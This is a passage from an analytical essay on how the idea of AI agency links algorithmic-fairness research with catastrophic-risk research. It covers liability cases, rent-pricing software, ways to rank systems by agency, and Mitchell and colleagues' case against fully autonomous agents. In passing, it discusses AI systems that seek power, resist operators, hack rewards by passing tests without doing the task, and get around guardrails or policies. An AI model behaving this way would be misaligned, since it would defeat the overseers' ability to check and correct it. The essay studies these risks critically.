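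Vicarious liability is a closer fit. It makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. In the legal section of the website AI Myths, which Leufer edited, Rachel Jang warns that companies could use legal personhood for AI to evade responsibility. Jang suggests that existing law may be enough, since vicarious liability could make owners pay for what their systems do and strict product liability could make suppliers pay for harm caused by defective systems. AI Myths thus reaches much the same remedy as Chan and colleagues, even though it calls AI agency a myth.

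Air Canada soon tried the excuse before a tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later said this wasn't possible. Moffatt brought a small claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada*).

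This case gives both sides some support. The airline used agency as an excuse, as the critics had feared, and the excuse failed, as Chan and colleagues would have wanted. But the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of a tool, not as an agent for which the airline answered as principal, and thought it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

California has since come closer to Chan and colleagues' position. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in effect since January 2026, forbids anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts reports that some developers had attempted this defence. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman behind the bill, presented it as a guardrail that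 would hold up as the technology evolved. The law defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so it recognises degrees of autonomy but bars the defence at every level.

Defendants can no longer blame the AI, but they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a case about a rent program, the landlord and the software's owner can each blame the other. Chan and colleagues' emphasis on unforeseen outcomes could help a defendant who argues that nobody could have predicted the harm. Their call to anticipate harm weakens that argument, because a company will find it harder to claim surprise at a kind of failure that researchers have already described in print.

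Courts may not need to settle who deserves blame before making somebody pay. Vierkant (2026), in *Does Accountability Require Agency?*, observes that accountability could be purely instrumental, a practice people adopt for its good consequences. On that view, a company should pay if doing so makes future systems safer. Any deterrence has to work through people, because an employee can lose a job or go to prison, whereas a program has nothing to lose. The principal-agent reply is right that a system can have agency while its owner bears the responsibility, but whether the owner actually bears it depends on the law.

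### Does the paper treat agentic AI as inevitable?

Techno-determinism is the belief that technology follows a fixed course and determines how society develops. Chan and colleagues accept that this belief is dangerous. Treating progress as inevitable lets developers escape accountability and makes regulation look pointless. Explaining harm by the technology alone also leaves out the social and cultural structures around it.

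They answer that people can campaign to ban some agentic systems while doing research to limit the damage if the campaign fails. They admit that this research might make deployment look inevitable, and reply only that researchers can largely avoid the problem by framing their work thoughtfully. A better defence is that people could change most of the pressures they expect to increase agency, such as profit, military rivalry, prestige and weak regulation. Even when agency emerges unplanned from a larger model, somebody has decided to pay for the training.

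Seth Lazar defends anticipation more carefully in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argues that researchers should ask what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems entered today's institutions, rather than try to predict how the world will turn out. For example, AI agents would probably concentrate power further in an economy that large platforms already dominate, but that is one tendency among many and does not prove that platforms will win.

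Chan and colleagues' argument is mostly conditional in this way. Lazar thinks much of the theory of existential risk is not conditional, because some of its proponents expect superintelligent AI to end human life whatever kind of world it enters. If he is right, Chan and colleagues also avoided the part of the catastrophic-risk case most open to the charge of determinism by leaving out extinction. Lazar is not a detached judge, because he commented on their paper before publication and has since written with Chan.

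He also argues that fairness research is itself an example of successful anticipation. Its researchers warned early that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and he believes the harm has been less severe than readers of that literature might have feared because people acted on the warnings. He gives no figures, and nobody knows how much discrimination there would have been otherwise. Still, fairness researchers were already used to anticipating harms, and Chan and colleagues asked them to do the same for systems that companies had not yet widely deployed.

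### The remedies and the agency threshold

Most of the proposed remedies come from fairness research. Audits normally examine systems already in use, which may be too late if the harm is hard to reverse, so Chan and colleagues suggest small experiments and simulations before deployment. They caution that finding harm in such a study is a reason to investigate further, but finding none does not show that the system is safe.

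They also recommend datasheets, which document a dataset, and model cards, which document a trained model's performance and intended uses. Timnit Gebru was lead author of the datasheet proposal, and Margaret Mitchell was lead author of the model card proposal. Both had criticised the pause letter less than three months before the conference, so these tools suited the audience. A newer tool, the reward report, would record what a system appears to be optimising.

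Other proposals would slow development or bring it under public control. Governments could limit computing power, though Chan and colleagues warn that tracking its use would create serious privacy risks. A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration could examine each algorithm before release. Communities could gain more say over the data companies use for training.

The most distinctive proposal is that society agree on a threshold of agency and bar any system above it from operating in certain consequential sectors, such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. Chan and colleagues cite as a precedent the campaign by fairness researchers against using deep learning to predict criminality.

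The precedent is imperfect, because that campaign rejected a use outright, whereas a threshold would permit the same use by a less agentic system. A simple risk score that keeps defendants in jail would presumably be allowed. No one could apply the threshold yet, because the framework has no overall score for agency. Chan and colleagues call for measures of agency and point to early benchmarks for planning and goal-directedness. Any measure would also be open to evasion. A company could lower its system's directness of impact, at least on paper, by employing someone to approve every decision without reading it.

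### What each side gives up

Under this framing, fairness researchers give up the view that AI is just a tool. The Mozilla Foundation's *Debunking 8 Harmful Myths About AI* describes machine learning as a tool that people use to do things. An article from the Oxford Internet Institute connects this view with a humanist idea of agency, which requires forethought, intention and self-reflection, abilities that machines currently lack. Chan and colleagues do not claim that machines have these abilities, but their framing requires fairness researchers to study how a system chooses its means, because harm can follow even when the maker meant well and the user gave sensible instructions.

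The tool view has two advantages that are hard to replace. It traces a harm directly to the people who built or used the tool, without any theory of principals. It also makes loss of control easy to dismiss, since nobody worries about a tool escaping. Once we accept that agency comes in degrees, a fairness researcher who thinks loss of control is far-fetched has to argue about how much agency AI systems are likely to have.

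Catastrophic-risk researchers who adopt the framing give up the special priority of extinction. Many people in the field consider extinction different in kind from other harms because it would kill everyone and prevent all future generations from existing, so even a small chance of it could outweigh a great deal of present suffering. Chan and colleagues discuss rents, the concentration of power and power-seeking machines without ranking them or estimating their probability, so a reader could accept their whole argument and still conclude that housing should come first.

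### Why does the paper not mention extinction?

The word "extinction" does not appear in the paper. "Existential" appears only in the name of John Burden's research centre and in the title of an article by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp on how to study existential risk. Chan and colleagues cite that article for the criticism that researchers rely too much on technological solutions and neglect structural causes. But they describe these researchers as "some who study the harms of more agentic systems", which obscures the field being criticized.

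A change of position is the least likely explanation. In the Future of Life Institute profile, which lists the same affiliation as the paper, Chan writes that a being of superior intelligence would probably outcompete humans if its goals were misaligned with theirs, and sees no solution on track for 2035. The profile is undated, so it cannot prove what Chan believed in June 2023. But David Krueger, who helped direct the paper, was still warning of catastrophe that November.

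Tact is a better explanation. One reason for hope given in Chan's profile is that it seems feasible to convince machine-learning researchers that safety is important. Someone with that aim would have good reason to avoid a word that many people at FAccT associated with distraction from present harms. But the paper's social concerns do not look like mere packaging. In the same profile, Chan warns that conflict between AI systems could cause a catastrophe even if each did what its makers wanted, and calls for a global, democratically accountable body to oversee the use of advanced AI.

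The omission also has more ordinary possible explanations. The evidence of power-seeking in 2023 was mostly what language models wrote about themselves, which could not support a claim about extinction, and the 22 authors may have disagreed about the danger. None of them has publicly explained the omission, as far as the paper, the profiles and Krueger's interview show.

The paper's remedies are weaker than those in Chan's profile. In the profile, nobody would deploy a model that exceeded the threshold, and society might decide not to build certain systems until researchers knew whether alignment was solvable. The paper proposes only keeping highly agentic systems out of certain sectors. That could be reasonable for a program that might mishandle loans or medical records, but it would do little against a system that people could no longer stop, because such a system could do harm from outside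 those sectors.

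## Can one scale of agency hold both kinds of harm?

According to the single-scale claim, present algorithmic harms and loss of control lie on one continuum, ordered by agency. The claim depends on three premises:

1. Agency comes in degrees, so we can rank systems by how much of it they have.
2. Harm tends to grow with agency.
3. Present algorithmic harms and loss of control both arise from agency.

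If all three are true, a program that sets rents and an AI that nobody can switch off differ only in degree, and the people who study them share a subject. Chan and colleagues' own argument requires less. They expect increasingly agentic systems to bring harms worth anticipating, which could be true even if most bias has nothing to do with agency.

### Ranking systems without weights

A property can come in degrees even if we can't rank everything that has it. Athletic ability comes in degrees, but it isn't obvious whether a champion sprinter has more of it than a champion weightlifter. Agency has the same problem, because it combines four characteristics and Chan and colleagues don't say how much each one counts.

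Without weights for the four characteristics, we can only be sure that one system is more agentic than another if no choice of weights would reverse the ranking. System A is more agentic than system B if A is at least as high on underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning, and higher on at least one of them. If A is higher on one characteristic and B on another, the framework doesn't rank them. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order.

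The table applies the rule to five systems.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail risk score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rent-setting software | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Factory robot | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Current coding agent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

*The author's own illustrative ratings, from 0 (none) to 3 (high). Nobody has measured these systems on a common scale.*

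A bail score is a formula that estimates from past cases how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, and a judge decides how to use it. It doesn't plan, but it gets a point for long-term planning because Chan and colleagues also count predictions over a long time horizon. The coding agent decides for itself which files to read and change, and each step depends on the last. It gets only 2 for directness because a programmer often reviews its changes before they go live. It also gets 2 for goal-directedness, which Chan and colleagues define by a particular quantifiable objective. A recommender has one, such as viewing time, whereas a coding agent takes on whatever task the user types.

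The rule ranks only five of the ten possible pairs among the five systems. The recommender is more agentic than the rent software, the bail score and the factory robot. The rent software and the coding agent are each more agentic than the bail score. The rule cannot rank the factory robot against the bail score, the rent software or the coding agent, because the robot acts more directly than any of them but is lower on other characteristics. It also cannot rank the coding agent against the rent software or the recommender.

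Weighting the dimensions would settle these cases, but the ranking would then depend on the weights. If we add up the ratings, the recommender and the coding agent tie at 10. The coding agent scores higher, 16 to 14, if underspecification and planning count double, and the recommender leads by the same margin if directness and goal-directedness count double instead. The bail score and the factory robot also tie at 4, and their order depends on the same choice. The weights are unlikely to be neutral between the two communities. Catastrophic-risk researchers would probably stress planning, because they worry about systems that pursue power over time. Fairness researchers, who have long studied what happens when no human reviews a decision, might care more about directness.

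Adding the ratings also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, and that a step in planning equals a step in directness. Multiplying them would better fit Chan and colleagues' remark that the characteristics matter "particularly in combination". The factory robot would then score zero, which agrees with their puzzling claim that such robots have no agency. But any system that needed a person's approval for every action would also score zero, however elaborate its plans.

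The ranking depends less on the weights near the top. If the coding agent's owner stopped reviewing its work and its makers trained it hard on one measurable objective, it would score 3 on every characteristic and outrank the other four systems whatever the weights. Catastrophic-risk researchers worry most about systems like this, and the framework identifies them. It is less helpful with the systems fairness researchers usually study, which tend to score high on some characteristics and low on others.

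It also works well for comparing successive systems that do the same job. The program that compiles a literature review scores higher than the search engine on three characteristics and probably lower on none, so it is more agentic however the characteristics are weighted. Most of Chan and colleagues' predictions are comparisons of this kind, so they can say that agency is increasing without a scale that ranks every system.

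### Why harm might grow with agency

There are good reasons to expect more agentic systems to do more harm. A system that needs less human intervention gives people fewer chances to catch its mistakes. It also has more ways to reach its goal, and some of them may be more harmful than anything a human would have tried.

This reasoning compares systems that differ only in agency, but real systems usually differ in other ways too, such as how many people they affect. Chan and colleagues urge caution about social media because of the platforms' "sheer scale", noting that Facebook has almost three billion users. That scale would be a reason for caution even if Facebook's feed had very little agency.

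AI systems can also harm people by failing to work. Chan and colleagues cite work by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others, who argue that deployed systems often do not work, and that some are given impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a person's appearance. Underspecification measures how far a system *can* accomplish a goal without instructions, so a program that fails at its task has less agency on that count. Improving such a program could increase its agency and reduce the harm at the same time.

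Chan and colleagues offer no data on whether harm grows with agency, so in 2023 the premise was a plausible hypothesis. They call for measures of agency partly so that researchers can study when agency causes harm or is correlated with it. Rent-setting software is their best example for testing the hypothesis, because economists and government lawyers have since examined the software closely.

### The rent case since 2023

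The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing explaining the government's settlement with RealPage, describes how the company's newer pricing software works. One model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat, and two others predict how likely current tenants are to renew. The software uses these predictions, among other inputs, to estimate supply and demand at a building and recommend a price. It drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including applications, signed leases and renewal offers. The government also alleged that rules called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents above the competitive level.

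Rents might rise under pricing software because landlords are coordinating, or because the software responds sooner to rising demand. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate the two explanations. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software and when, then matched this with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

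The software did make rents more responsive. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it charged less and filled more flats than similar buildings that did not. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and left more flats empty.

To test for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim compared two models of how landlords set rents. In the first, each landlord maximises its own profit and loses the tenants who move elsewhere when it raises the rent. In the second, a group of landlords maximises joint profit and can charge more, because some of those tenants move to other buildings in the group. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how readily renters in ten cities switch between buildings, calculated the markups each model implied, and tested which model fitted the data better. The test favoured joint profit maximisation among landlords who used the same software, but there was no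 significant evidence of it between users of rival programs.

They estimated that the extra markup averaged $25 a month per flat in 2019, with such software in use for about 4.2 million flats. The size is uncertain, however. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) give $53. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gives $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC. The White House estimate separates the cost of coordination from any benefit of better pricing.

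Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithm and did not detect any act of coordination. They tested only whether prices looked like those of landlords maximising joint profit. With two other economists, they are still working on whether innocent information sharing could explain the price increases. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) points out that landlords who know more about the market may set different prices without colluding. The data also cover only 2005 to 2019, before the rent increases that made the software notorious.

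The courts have not resolved the matter either. The government sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025, in which the company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). A judge in North Carolina approved it, according to WSOC-TV, and by July 2026 the Justice Department (2026) described the judgment as entered. Several states are still pursuing their own claims, which they say the federal deal does not affect (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

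The renters' separate settlement ended a class action against RealPage and many large landlords. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court "has not decided who is right or wrong".

Since 2023, economists have produced serious statistical evidence that users of the same software set prices as if they were coordinating, but nobody has proved collusion. This evidence is stronger than what Chan and colleagues had, and it supports their choice of example. It gives much less support to the premise that harm grows with agency. The software presumably had much the same agency in the recession, when it lowered rents relative to other buildings, as in the recovery, when it raised them. Its users also charged more where a larger share of the neighbourhood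 used it, though shared changes in costs could explain part of that pattern.

The settlement terms also suggest that agency was not the government's main concern. RealPage may no longer feed competitors' confidential data into its recommendations, with narrow exceptions, and may train its models only on confidential data that are at least a year old and do not come from active leases. A few terms do limit directness of impact. RealPage may not impede landlords who want to override a price, and each landlord must set the conditions under which the software accepts prices automatically. But a landlord may let the software set the rent, as long as it uses the landlord's own data or public information.

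One of Calder-Wang and Kim's results suggests that delegation has an effect apart from data sharing. Their test also favoured the hypothesis of coordination among users of Lease Rent Options, a program that RealPage bought in 2017. According to the government's complaint, this program needed less confidential data than RealPage's original software. But landlords typed the data in themselves and sometimes included confidential information, so the result is hard to interpret. Even if shared delegation was the cause, the four characteristics would not capture it, because they describe one system at a time and this harm depends on how many competitors delegate to the same agent.

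### Discrimination with almost no agency

*Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs had no goals and made no plans, yet they made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. How much agency they had would not explain this gap. It makes more sense to ask whose faces were in the training photographs and whether anybody had checked the error rates for each group.

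Bail scores can discriminate in an equally simple way. If police arrest people in one neighbourhood more often than people elsewhere who behave the same, a score based on arrests will rate the neighbourhood's residents as riskier. A clerk adding up the points by hand would produce the same ratings. The software makes the process faster and perhaps more authoritative, but the unfairness comes from the arrest records and the decision to use them.

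Some harms happen before a system produces any output. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several risks that are studied almost entirely by fairness researchers, including data collection without consent and the unequal effects of AI on the climate. A company that trains a model on people's private photographs has wronged them even if nobody runs the model. Another of these risks, the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision, depends on the institution that uses the system. A benefits office can refuse to hear appeals whether it uses a fixed formula or an elaborate agent.

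Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers from the two main fairness conferences by the risks they address. The largest category by far was "discrimination, exclusion and toxicity", and the most frequent specific risk was bias in automated decision-making. Some automated decision systems have considerable agency, but a system can be biased without it. A scale ordered by agency would therefore put much of what fairness researchers care about near the bottom, next to harmless systems.

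### Catastrophe without agency

Catastrophic-risk researchers also study dangers that require little agency from an AI system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list more efficient design of biochemical weapons, AI-assisted coups and more effective cyberattacks among the risks these researchers address. A model that only answers questions could help someone design a pathogen. The person would choose the goal, make the plan and carry it out, so the model would rate low on directness and planning even if millions of people died.

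More agency could make some misuse easier. The leader of a coup normally needs soldiers and officials, who might refuse to take part, and AI systems that can do their jobs without supervision would remove that obstacle. A weapon designer who needs only one crucial piece of advice would gain less from added agency, because the danger in that case depends mainly on what information the model can provide.

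Institutions can also fail slowly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list includes accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms add up to a disaster. This can happen even when the system involved has no goals of its own. Suppose several health ministries dismiss most of their disease inspectors because a simple risk score seems to do the inspectors' work. If an epidemic then arrives that the score was never meant to detect, few people will be left who know what to do.

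Defenders of the single-scale claim can answer that it concerns loss of control, which is only part of catastrophic-risk research. This is a good answer to the misuse cases, where the problem is who controls the system. It works less well for dependence, because people can also become unable to correct or stop a system simply because too much relies on it. For example, a government that pays every pension through an old program that nobody understands cannot safely switch it off, even though the program only applies fixed rules.

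Most catastrophic-risk researchers have in mind a different kind of case, in which the system itself resists attempts to stop it. Agency seems necessary there, because a system cannot resist its operators effectively without pursuing a goal and choosing its own means. So the premise that both kinds of harm arise from agency is most convincing for this form of loss of control, and much less convincing for dependence, misuse or bias.

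### Agency as an amplifier

A more defensible version of the single-scale claim is that agency amplifies harms it does not cause. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues have since drawn a similar distinction between inherent and amplified risks. If a hiring program that undervalues women's applications only gives a recruiter a list of suggestions, the recruiter may notice who is missing. If the program searches for candidates, interviews them and sends out rejections for a thousand employers, the same bias affects many more women and fewer people are able to spot it.

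A simple formula makes the difference between the versions clearer. Suppose for the moment that a single number *a* could measure a system's agency, and let *b* be the harm that a flaw such as biased data would do in a system with almost none. Then:

harm = *b* × *m*(*a*) + *c*(*a*)

Here *m*(*a*) is the amplifier, which equals 1 when agency is very low, and *c*(*a*) is harm that would not exist without agency. Harm from the hiring program falls mostly under the first term, and harm from a system that seeks power because power helps with almost any goal falls mostly under *c*(*a*).

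If Chan and colleagues are right that even harmless goals could lead a system to seek power, correcting the objective may not be enough, and the formula needs *c*(*a*). Otherwise, one could try to do without the term by counting a badly specified objective as another flaw that agency amplifies, just as it amplifies biased data. The boat-racing program that circled for points had a bad objective and did no damage, but the same mistake in a system that ran a hospital might kill people. This approach has some appeal because catastrophic-risk researchers already tend to see a biased hiring program as one with the wrong objective.

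More agency may not always amplify harm. Removing a person from the process makes little difference if that person was not really checking the program's output. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90% of the rents that RealPage recommended, so full automation might have changed few prices. A more agentic hiring program might even reduce harm by looking for evidence that an application form left out. Experiments could test these possibilities, but they would need the measures of agency that Chan and colleagues asked for.

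If the amplifier version is right, both communities have a reason to study agency, but catastrophic-risk researchers have the stronger one. Limiting agency would prevent most of *c*(*a*), and so much of what they fear. It would also keep the biased hiring program from spreading its bias as far, but the program would still do the harm *b*. To get rid of *b*, a fairness researcher has to work on the data, the institution, or the decision to automate at all.

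### A continuum of human agency

By 2026, researchers had not generally accepted the single-scale claim. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh end their study of the divide with five open questions, including whether a single framework could treat current bias and future loss of control as points on one continuum. They do not answer this question, but they suggest Kasirzadeh's work on existential risk as a possible starting point.

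Their continuum of "power asymmetry and loss of human agency" also differs from the one that Chan and colleagues' argument implies. It measures what people lose, while Chan and colleagues' four characteristics measure how agentic a machine is. Chan and colleagues connect the two when they warn of people giving up their own agency to machines.

A system's agency may not match how much agency people lose because of it. A bail score has little agency, but it may help to keep someone in jail, where they lose most of theirs. A coding agent can have a great deal of agency while its user loses almost none, because the user can read the code and delete it. The difference often depends on who delegated. The programmer chose to use the agent, while a court chose the bail score for the defendant. Defendants and tenants are neither principals nor agents, so a measure of how much the principal delegates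 can miss what happens to them.

A scale of human losses would again cover the people whom fairness researchers study, including those harmed by low-agency systems. But power asymmetry and loss of human agency are different quantities, and each can affect a few people severely or many people slightly. Somebody would still have to decide whether a defendant's months in jail rank above or below a small loss of self-government for a whole country.

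## How did algorithmic-fairness researchers receive the agency framing?

Fairness researchers have mostly adopted the agency framing with changes. Those who engage with it tend to accept that handing more decisions to AI systems brings more risk, but they usually replace Chan and colleagues' four characteristics or the word "agency". A few use the characteristics unchanged, while others reject talk of AI agents as hype.

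Few researchers have commented directly on the paper. Many who cite it give it only a clause, and critics of the vocabulary mainly have companies and journalists in mind. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, are not known to have replied to it. Its reception therefore has to be inferred largely from how people used the idea.

### Acceptance and passing mentions

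FAccT's acceptance of the paper suggests that the reviewers considered it relevant to fairness research, though the audience may not have agreed with it. In 2024, Chan, David Krueger and Nitarshan Rajkumar published another paper at FAccT with nine other authors. "Visibility into AI Agents" called for new ways to see what agents are made of and how they work.

Other researchers at the conference were slower to take up the subject. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) report in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that FAccT work on oversight has mostly dealt with conventional AI and has only recently turned to generative AI and agents. They interviewed 17 developers about supervising coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers.

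Dhanorkar and colleagues cite Chan's 2023 paper as an example of work on harm and as a source on reward hacking, but they don't use the four characteristics. They describe reward hacking as producing the right output for the wrong reasons, which is looser than the usual meaning of collecting the reward without doing the task. Still, a concept from catastrophic-risk research reached a study of everyday office work through a FAccT paper. It was relevant there because some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, so they would not notice if an agent passed the tests without solving the problem.

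Researchers who need a definition of an AI agent often choose a newer one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) lists Chan's paper among several attempts at a definition, then adopts Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's from 2025, which describes agents as systems that can pursue goals in several domains with little outside control, and whose actions are becoming more complex and consequential.

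*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build agents, also cites Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. It traces risks to four features of agents: autonomy, goal complexity, adaptability and the complexity of their surroundings. Chan and colleagues gave the same kind of explanation in 2023, with a different list of features. The developers in the study raised ten risks, three of which an existing atlas of AI risks did not fully capture. Agents could break the written policies meant to restrain them, and errors and delays could compound from one step to the next.

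### From four characteristics to a list of products

*The AI Agent Index*, the first edition of the survey of agentic systems, is the clearest case of researchers simply adopting the agency framing. It attributes biased outputs, false statements and leaks of private data to the models on which agents run, and new risks to underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. For example, a chatbot that writes malicious code usually does harm only if a person runs the code, whereas an agent can break into a website by itself.

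The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, appeared at FAccT in 2026 and made larger changes. Its compilers had to decide which products counted as agents, but the 2023 framework has no cut-off. They therefore combined it with two others, one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and one by Feng and colleagues, and set four requirements.

| Requirement | Closest characteristic in the 2023 paper | How the compilers applied it |
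|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Directness of impact | The agent can do most tasks independently but still needs its user for critical decisions |
| Goal complexity | Goal-directedness and long-term planning | Given a high-level task, it can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself |
| Environmental interaction | Directness of impact | It can change things on a computer and choose its own tools |
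| Generality | Underspecification | It can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks |

*The matching in the middle column is approximate.*

These requirements make the framework usable, but a product must meet all four to be included, so agency is no longer purely a matter of degree. The compilers also admitted only general-purpose agents. This excluded rent-setting software and video recommenders, however much agency they had, even though Chan and colleagues had used those cases to interest fairness researchers.

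The compilers' questions about the remaining 30 products were mostly about documentation and accountability, which would be familiar topics to a fairness researcher. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that developers had published nothing for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and that only four products came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Most agents did not, by default, tell users or third parties that they were AI. The compilers describe highly agentic systems as a risk factor for both crises of accountability and loss of control, so they accept the connection the 2023 paper was trying to make.

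This is weak evidence that fairness researchers adopted the framing more widely, though, because the framework's most thorough users at FAccT include one of its authors and a regular collaborator. Yawen Duan co-wrote both the 2023 paper and the second index, and Stephen Casper, one of the index's two senior authors, had already published with Chan and Krueger.

### Mitchell and colleagues' case against full autonomy

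Margaret Mitchell's response is more telling because she came to the subject from fairness research. She co-led an AI ethics team at Google with Gebru and co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 paper for the "urgent need to anticipate and address risks of increasing agency". All four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

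"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" defines AI agents as software that can create plans suited to its context in environments that are not fully predictable. The paper adapts a five-level scale from earlier work by Aymeric Roucher and others. A system's level depends on how much of the program's course the AI model determines.

| Level | What the model determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
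| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Prints a summary of an email |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program follows | Sends a complaint to one of two departments |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to enter | Opens a calendar and fills in a date |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Writes to guests until it has found a date for a meeting |
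| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to organise the meeting |

*The examples are illustrative and do not come from Mitchell and colleagues.*

To see what changes from one level to the next, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They drew up 14 values that agents might help or harm, such as privacy and accuracy, and looked for three patterns:

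- inherent risks, which exist at every level because the underlying model has flaws;
- countervailing relationships, in which more autonomy brings both risks and opportunities;
- amplified risks, in which more autonomy makes an existing weakness worse.

A value can show more than one pattern. Privacy, security, safety and flexibility show only amplified risk. Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust and truthfulness show both amplified and inherent risk. The other five values (assistiveness, efficiency, relevance, equity and sustainability) show a countervailing relationship.

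Inaccuracy is the simplest example of how agency can amplify a model's problems. When a language model gets a fact wrong, it gives a wrong answer, which a person may notice. If the model also chooses tools, the same error can lead it to the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent later steps build on the mistake. Benthall and Clark (2025) calculate in *Validity Is What You Need* that an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes four steps correctly about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never catches one. An agent that checks its own work would do better, so agency tends to amplify errors but doesn't always do so.

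Mitchell and colleagues find that the risks and benefits for equity, the value closest to the traditional concerns of fairness research, are largely inherent. A model that learned from unfair data will be unfair at any level of autonomy. In their view, autonomy mainly adds a greater risk of job loss, as the system becomes less like a tool and more like an artificial worker. So even fairness researchers sympathetic to the agency framing don't think bias depends much on agency.

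Mitchell and colleagues' discussion of safety is closer to catastrophic-risk research. They warn that actions that look safe individually could combine to cause harm, and that an agent might devise a process that gets around a guardrail. They compare this to instrumental convergence and "the classic paperclip maximizer problem". Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, was using Bostrom's thought experiment to explain a risk of products already on sale, two years after the dispute over the pause letter.

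They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They add that people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence if it is ever developed. Their position on agents is stricter than the threshold Chan and colleagues proposed, which would only have kept highly agentic systems out of certain sectors.

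Mitchell and colleagues say their analysis "reveals" that risk rises with autonomy, but they judged this from what other people had written and did not measure harm at any level of autonomy. They say the risks of humanlikeness exist at every level but do not explain why autonomy would worsen them, so their reasoning does not support the pattern they assign to it. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although in their own analysis usefulness to the user increases with each level. Their best reply is that a semi-autonomous agent could provide most of that usefulness at less risk, which is plausible but also untested.

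Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The episode is a good argument for keeping a person between a machine and an irreversible act, which Chan and colleagues call low directness of impact. But the computers involved wrote no code and made no plans, so the example does little to clarify the difference between the fourth level and the fifth.

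About a month after the paper came out, the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect released an agent called Manus. In All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, Mitchell called it "an example of the things I was worried about", since its makers advertised the qualities she had warned against, including full autonomy. Her own employer was distributing SmolAgents, a toolkit for building agents. Mitchell said it used a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach, and that this reflected the same ethical concerns. The line she wants to draw therefore depends heavily on how well such constraints work.

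An audience member asked whether the problem of bias had been solved. Mitchell said it had not, and that people who had begun to care about it, largely thanks to Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, "don't care as much anymore". In All Tech Is Human's account, she compares this change to a pendulum and does not attribute it to concern about agents or extinction.

### Why they prefer "autonomy"

Mitchell and colleagues avoid the term "agency" because of what philosophers usually mean by it. On the common view, an agent acts intentionally, and we explain its actions by its beliefs, its desires and its capacity to act for reasons. AI systems are not known to have such mental states, so it is questionable whether they have agency at all. Mitchell and colleagues therefore see no philosophical benefit of "agency" that might offset the added risks, and they consider "autonomy" the better term for what increases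 from level to level.

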